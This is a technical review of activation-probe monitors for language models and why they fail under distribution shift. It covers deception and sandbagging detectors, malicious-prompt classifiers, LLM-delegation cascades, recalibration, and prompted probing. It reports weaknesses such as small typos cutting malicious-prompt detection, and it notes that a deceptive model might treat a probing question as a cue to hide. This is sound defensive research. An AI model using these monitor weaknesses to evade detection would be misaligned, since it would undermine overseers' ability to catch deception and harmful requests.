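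The same limit probably applies to the long attacks on Gemini that the mean-pooled linear probe missed. A language model could catch only those that scored above $\tau_1$, and mean pooling probably kept most of their scores below that threshold.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the high-stakes task of McKenzie and colleagues. A user asked how to damage someone's car, and the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The probe gave the conversation a high-stakes probability of almost zero. The conversation ranked 100th for uncertainty in a batch of 128, so a system that sent the most uncertain 20% to a language model left the error uncorrected. The language model would have classified the conversation correctly.

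One remedy is a second probe, trained to predict how much the language model's answer would improve on the first probe's. When the system could pass 35% of inputs to the language model, choosing them with the second probe raised AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over choosing them by uncertainty. But the second probe was trained on labelled examples from the same four datasets used for testing, while the first was trained only on synthetic data. The second probe could also make confident errors on a new kind of input. The method's guarantees on cost and accuracy assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

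*$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) applies a related idea to diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text over many steps. It passes an input on when the input's intermediate states repeatedly fall near the probe's boundary. This gives the method several chances to catch an error, but it would still miss an input that stays far on the wrong side throughout. The paper describes calibration under distribution shift as an open problem.

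An RBF classifier might do better as the first stage. If its intercept lies between the two thresholds, it would pass inputs far from all its training data to the language model. When both classes in the two-coordinate example shift by −2.5, their centres score −0.28 and −0.04, so thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 would send both to the language model, while the tree would confidently call both negative. This is an inference from the formula. Wang, Ku and colleagues and Bergna and colleagues both tested Gaussian processes as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but not as the first stage of such a system. If a shift made most inputs unfamiliar, most would go to the language model, which would be expensive. And if the shift were −4, the positive centre would land exactly on the old negative centre, so the RBF classifier would call it negative with its highest confidence.

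## What reduces the loss under shift?

The remedy depends on what went wrong. If a classifier still ranks new inputs well, a new threshold may be enough. If it relies on a spurious feature, was trained on too few kinds of text or works from a weak signal, its builder has to change the coordinates, the training data or the text that the model processes. Most of the tests used linear probes, so the conclusions below about trees and kernels come mainly from the mathematics.

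### Choosing the directions

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes to detect deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes on 231 answers from role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie, and tested them on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader who must decide whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and is asked to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, it is instructed to do badly on some tasks.

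The AUROCs on these datasets were 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606. Yoo and Skapars then projected the activations onto the 100 leading principal components of the role-play data. Probes trained on the new datasets in these coordinates did well. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't generalize to the new datasets. The table gives AUROC for the two harder datasets.

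| Training data and coordinates | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| The new dataset itself, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A search chooses components using labelled examples from the new dataset. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on those examples. The probe's weights are still trained only on role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset.

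This result is an upper bound because the search used labelled examples from the new dataset, even though Yoo and Skapars scored the probes on separate examples. A developer facing an unexpected shift has no such examples, and one who had them could do slightly better by training on them directly. The search shows that a good set of directions exists, but it isn't a practical way to find them.

Simpler rules for choosing components generally worked less well than the search. The components with the most variance matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already did well. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations.

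Choosing components by their descriptions worked better. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in both of two runs. One of these separates denials and deflections from detailed answers. Using only those 19 closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the upper bound on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging, where the resulting probe was still poor. Some useful components also got low ratings. The search chose one component for both harder datasets, but the language model rated it 3 because it seemed to separate talk of medical leave from talk of project status.

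Yoo and Skapars tested only linear probes, on one model and one training set. Removing coordinates should help other classifiers too, because a tree can't split on a removed coordinate and an RBF kernel can't include it in a distance. The kernel might gain the most. With only 19 independent, standardised coordinates, squared distances between random inputs vary by about 32% of their average, against 2% with 4,096, so the kernel can distinguish near examples from far ones. A Recursive Feature Machine's learned distance doesn't protect in the same way, because it favours the directions that matter most on the training data.

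Removing a few suspicious features may achieve much less than keeping a few trusted ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* removed every shortcut it had identified in a detector of malicious prompts, and average AUROC went from 0.867 to 0.866. The paper attributes this to other features carrying the same information.

The choice of layer also affects which directions a probe can use. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple true and false statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes on middle layers classified both kinds of statement well. In-distribution accuracy did not reveal this difference, so a builder needs some shifted data to choose the layer, whichever classifier they use.

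Another option is to replace the coordinates with similarities to a fixed set of anchor examples. A linear probe on these similarities has the same form as a kernel classifier. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 when probes trained on one set of mathematics problems were tested on another. On safety tasks it made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.779 for probes on similarities and 0.783 for standard probes.

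### More kinds of training text

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, had four language models write training conversations for linear probes on Gemma-3-27B. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. A general request gave the four models a definition and one example. A detailed request also described the kinds of conversation to cover, one for each test set. The table gives AUROC on the test sets, averaged over the four models. The last column instead shows how well a probe trained on one kind of generated conversation did on the other kinds.

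| What the probe detects | General, 590 examples | Detailed, 80 examples | Detailed, 590 examples | One kind to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.887 | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 0.712 | 0.706 | 0.841 | 0.80 |

For high-stakes situations, 80 conversations of the right kinds were better than 590 from the general request. Detail made little difference for harmful replies and mattered most for instruction-following, where the kinds have less in common. For example, one kind is unjustified refusals and another is replies that contradict a document. On real conversations, an instruction probe trained on one kind had an AUROC of only 0.59 on the others.

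These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. Checkervarty used knowledge of how the test sets were made to write the detailed descriptions, and used labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training. A developer who guesses wrong about the kinds of traffic would gain less.

Checkervarty also gives a rule of thumb for the size of a mixed training set. With $K$ kinds of conversation and an average AUROC of $T$ from one kind to the others, the number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the right kind is roughly

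$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

If the kinds transfer perfectly, $T = 1$ and $R = 1$. If they transfer no better than chance, $T = 0.5$ and $R = K$, because only one example in $K$ is useful. For instruction-following, $K = 6$ and $T = 0.80$ give $R = 3$, while the measured value was about 5. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value in 20 of 27 cases.

Varied training data should help trees and RBF kernels at least as much as it helps linear probes, because outside the training data a tree's scores level off and an RBF kernel's scores fade. Trees and RBF kernels would probably need more examples of each kind than linear probes do. Checkervarty's study doesn't test either prediction.

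The study also doesn't show how well a probe trained on other models' text works on the monitored model's own replies, because other models wrote all the generated conversations and none of the tests used replies written by Gemma. This is a practical problem when misbehaviour is rare, since a developer may have few real examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a few positives can be enough when negatives are plentiful, though one of its main tasks was spam detection, which is easy for a language model. Some of the extra spam that a language model wrote for that paper was very repetitive, so adding examples doesn't guarantee more variety.

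### Asking the model first

A probe may fail because the activation it uses contains only a weak signal about the property. *Prompted probing* adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and applies the probe at the question's last token. Predicting the answer requires information about the property, so the model is more likely to gather that information at that token.

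In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained linear probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence. They then tested the probes on text in a different language or format, such as conversations instead of single messages. In all four combinations of topic and shift, prompted probes did at least as well on the new data as ordinary last-token probes with the same in-distribution AUROC. Prompting helped most when there were few training examples.

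In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ran a broader test on 13 datasets and three open models, holding out each dataset in turn. They compared several texts added after the user's message. The table shows by how many percentage points each text changed a linear probe's AUROC and its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the nine datasets with malicious prompts.

| Added text | AUROC: Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Detection: Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
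|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Asking the model to classify the prompt improved AUROC about as much with meaningless labels as with the labels "malicious" and "benign". The meaningful labels did improve detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. On Llama, they raised average detection from 31% to 51%, so the better probe still missed about half of the malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets.

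Some evidence supports this remedy for nonlinear probes. Averaged over the added texts, the AUROC of a small neural network probe rose by 0.9 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. Trees and kernel methods should benefit too, because the added text changes the activations before any classifier uses them. On Gemma, the directions from benign to malicious prompts had an average cosine of 0.18 between datasets. Adding the request to classify raised it to 0.90, so attacks from a new dataset should look more like those in training.

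Added text can help even if it isn't a question. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) introduced about three small typing errors into each message, mostly near the end. With these errors, a linear probe on the message's last token caught 85.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, down from 97.4%. A small neural network on the same token lost 12.5 points, compared with the linear probe's 12.0, so a more flexible classifier didn't solve the problem.

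Training the linear probe on messages with random typos restored detection to 93.8%. Adding about 30 tokens of fixed text and applying the probe at the end of that text worked better, at 98.7%. A typo changes the activation strongly at its own token, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens.

Tillman and Mossing warn that, when asked about its own output, a model that had learned to deceive might treat the question as a signal to hide something. An ordinary probe doesn't give the model this signal.

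### Moving the threshold

A new threshold can fix a probe that still ranks inputs well. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes to detect violations of written rules in 20 areas of regulation. AUROC was 0.952 within an area and 0.943 when they applied a probe to a different area. But thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced rates above about 26% in the worst 5% of these cross-area tests.

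The simplest way to recalibrate is to collect $n$ benign texts from the new source and put the threshold at their highest score. The chance that the true false alarm rate is still above $f$ is then at most

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a monitor flags none of 29 benign texts, we can be 95% sure that its false-positive rate is no higher than 10%. A limit of 5% takes 59 texts, and a limit of 1% takes 299. A few examples can therefore correct a badly misplaced threshold, but they can't set one precisely. They also need to come from the traffic the monitor will see, because curated sets of instructions can differ a lot from real users' messages, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out.

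The method works much less well on a single tree. In the earlier two-coordinate example, before any shift and with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, each benign text has a 2.3% chance of landing in the tree's positive leaf. The chance that at least one of 59 benign texts lands there is 74%. When that happens, the threshold rises to the tree's highest possible score, so the monitor never raises an alarm. A linear probe on the first coordinate would typically still catch about 95% of positives.

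After the earlier shift of −2.5, a new threshold fully repairs the linear probe, but it can't separate the positives and negatives that now share a leaf of the tree. Neither can a more elaborate correction of the scores. Platt scaling, for instance, fits $a$ and $b$ in

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

to a few labelled examples. Inputs with the same score $s$ still get the same probability $p$. The tree needs new cut-offs, and to learn those it needs new training data.

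A builder could correct the inputs instead of the scores, by subtracting the average benign activation in the new data and adding the average from the old data:

$$x' = x - \mu_{\text{new}} + \mu_{\text{old}}$$

Recentering the activations undoes the shift for any classifier, including trees and RBF kernels, if every activation has moved by the same vector. It wouldn't help if only the positives had moved. This follows from the geometry, and the recalibration studies here didn't test it.

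Accuracy can make recalibration look more useful than it is. Ben-Ami and colleagues applied one of their video probes to a new benchmark where only 13% of the cases were positive. Its AUROC was 0.748, but it labelled 99% of cases positive, so its accuracy was only 13.8%. Adjusting the threshold with eight labelled videos raised accuracy to 86.5%, but always answering "negative" would have given 86.9%. The adjustment removed most of the false positives, but accuracy couldn't show whether the probe was useful. On balanced datasets, where the original threshold was already nearly right, adjusting it with eight labelled videos lowered accuracy.

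Recalibration wouldn't have helped in the experiment with typing errors. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the detection rate fell 12 points even with a new threshold set to give 1% false alarms on the altered messages.

### A fair comparison of the three families

Researchers comparing linear probes, trees and kernels should save one set of activations and give every classifier the same layer, tokens, pooling rule, training examples and number of settings to try. They should choose the settings on a dataset left out of training, then test on another they haven't used at all.

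Testing on random held-out examples can overstate how well a probe will work on new datasets. In David, Fomin and LeVi's study, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on random held-out prompts. When they held out whole datasets, their five probe designs had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, a much larger drop than the typing errors caused.

For each held-out dataset, the study should report AUROC for the transferred classifier and for the same type of classifier trained on that dataset, as Klassert did for XGBoost. Comparing detection rates at the old threshold and at a recalibrated one would show how much of the loss a new threshold could recover. The study should also test trees on randomly rotated activations to show how much they depend on the original coordinates.

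A classifier that uses only the words of the text is another necessary baseline. Sadhu and colleagues held out each of 11 datasets in turn and compared their activation probe with a word-based classifier. Both had an average AUROC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on some datasets. On regulatory cases the probe scored 0.783 and the word-based classifier 0.523, while on legal questions they scored 0.549 and 0.865. Results from only one of these two datasets would have misleadingly suggested that one method was clearly better.

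The number of datasets matters more than the number of prompts in each. With nine datasets, even a classifier that wins on all of them can't get a two-sided p-value below $2/2^9 = 0.004$, and losing on one or two weakens the evidence considerably.

David and Fomin compared linear probes with small neural networks, pooling both over all tokens and holding out whole datasets. Without any added text, the network had a higher AUROC than the mean-pooled probe in all six combinations of model and layer, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. They don't give in-distribution results for these probes, so although the network did better on new datasets, its AUROC may not have dropped less than the probe's. They also didn't test trees or kernels.
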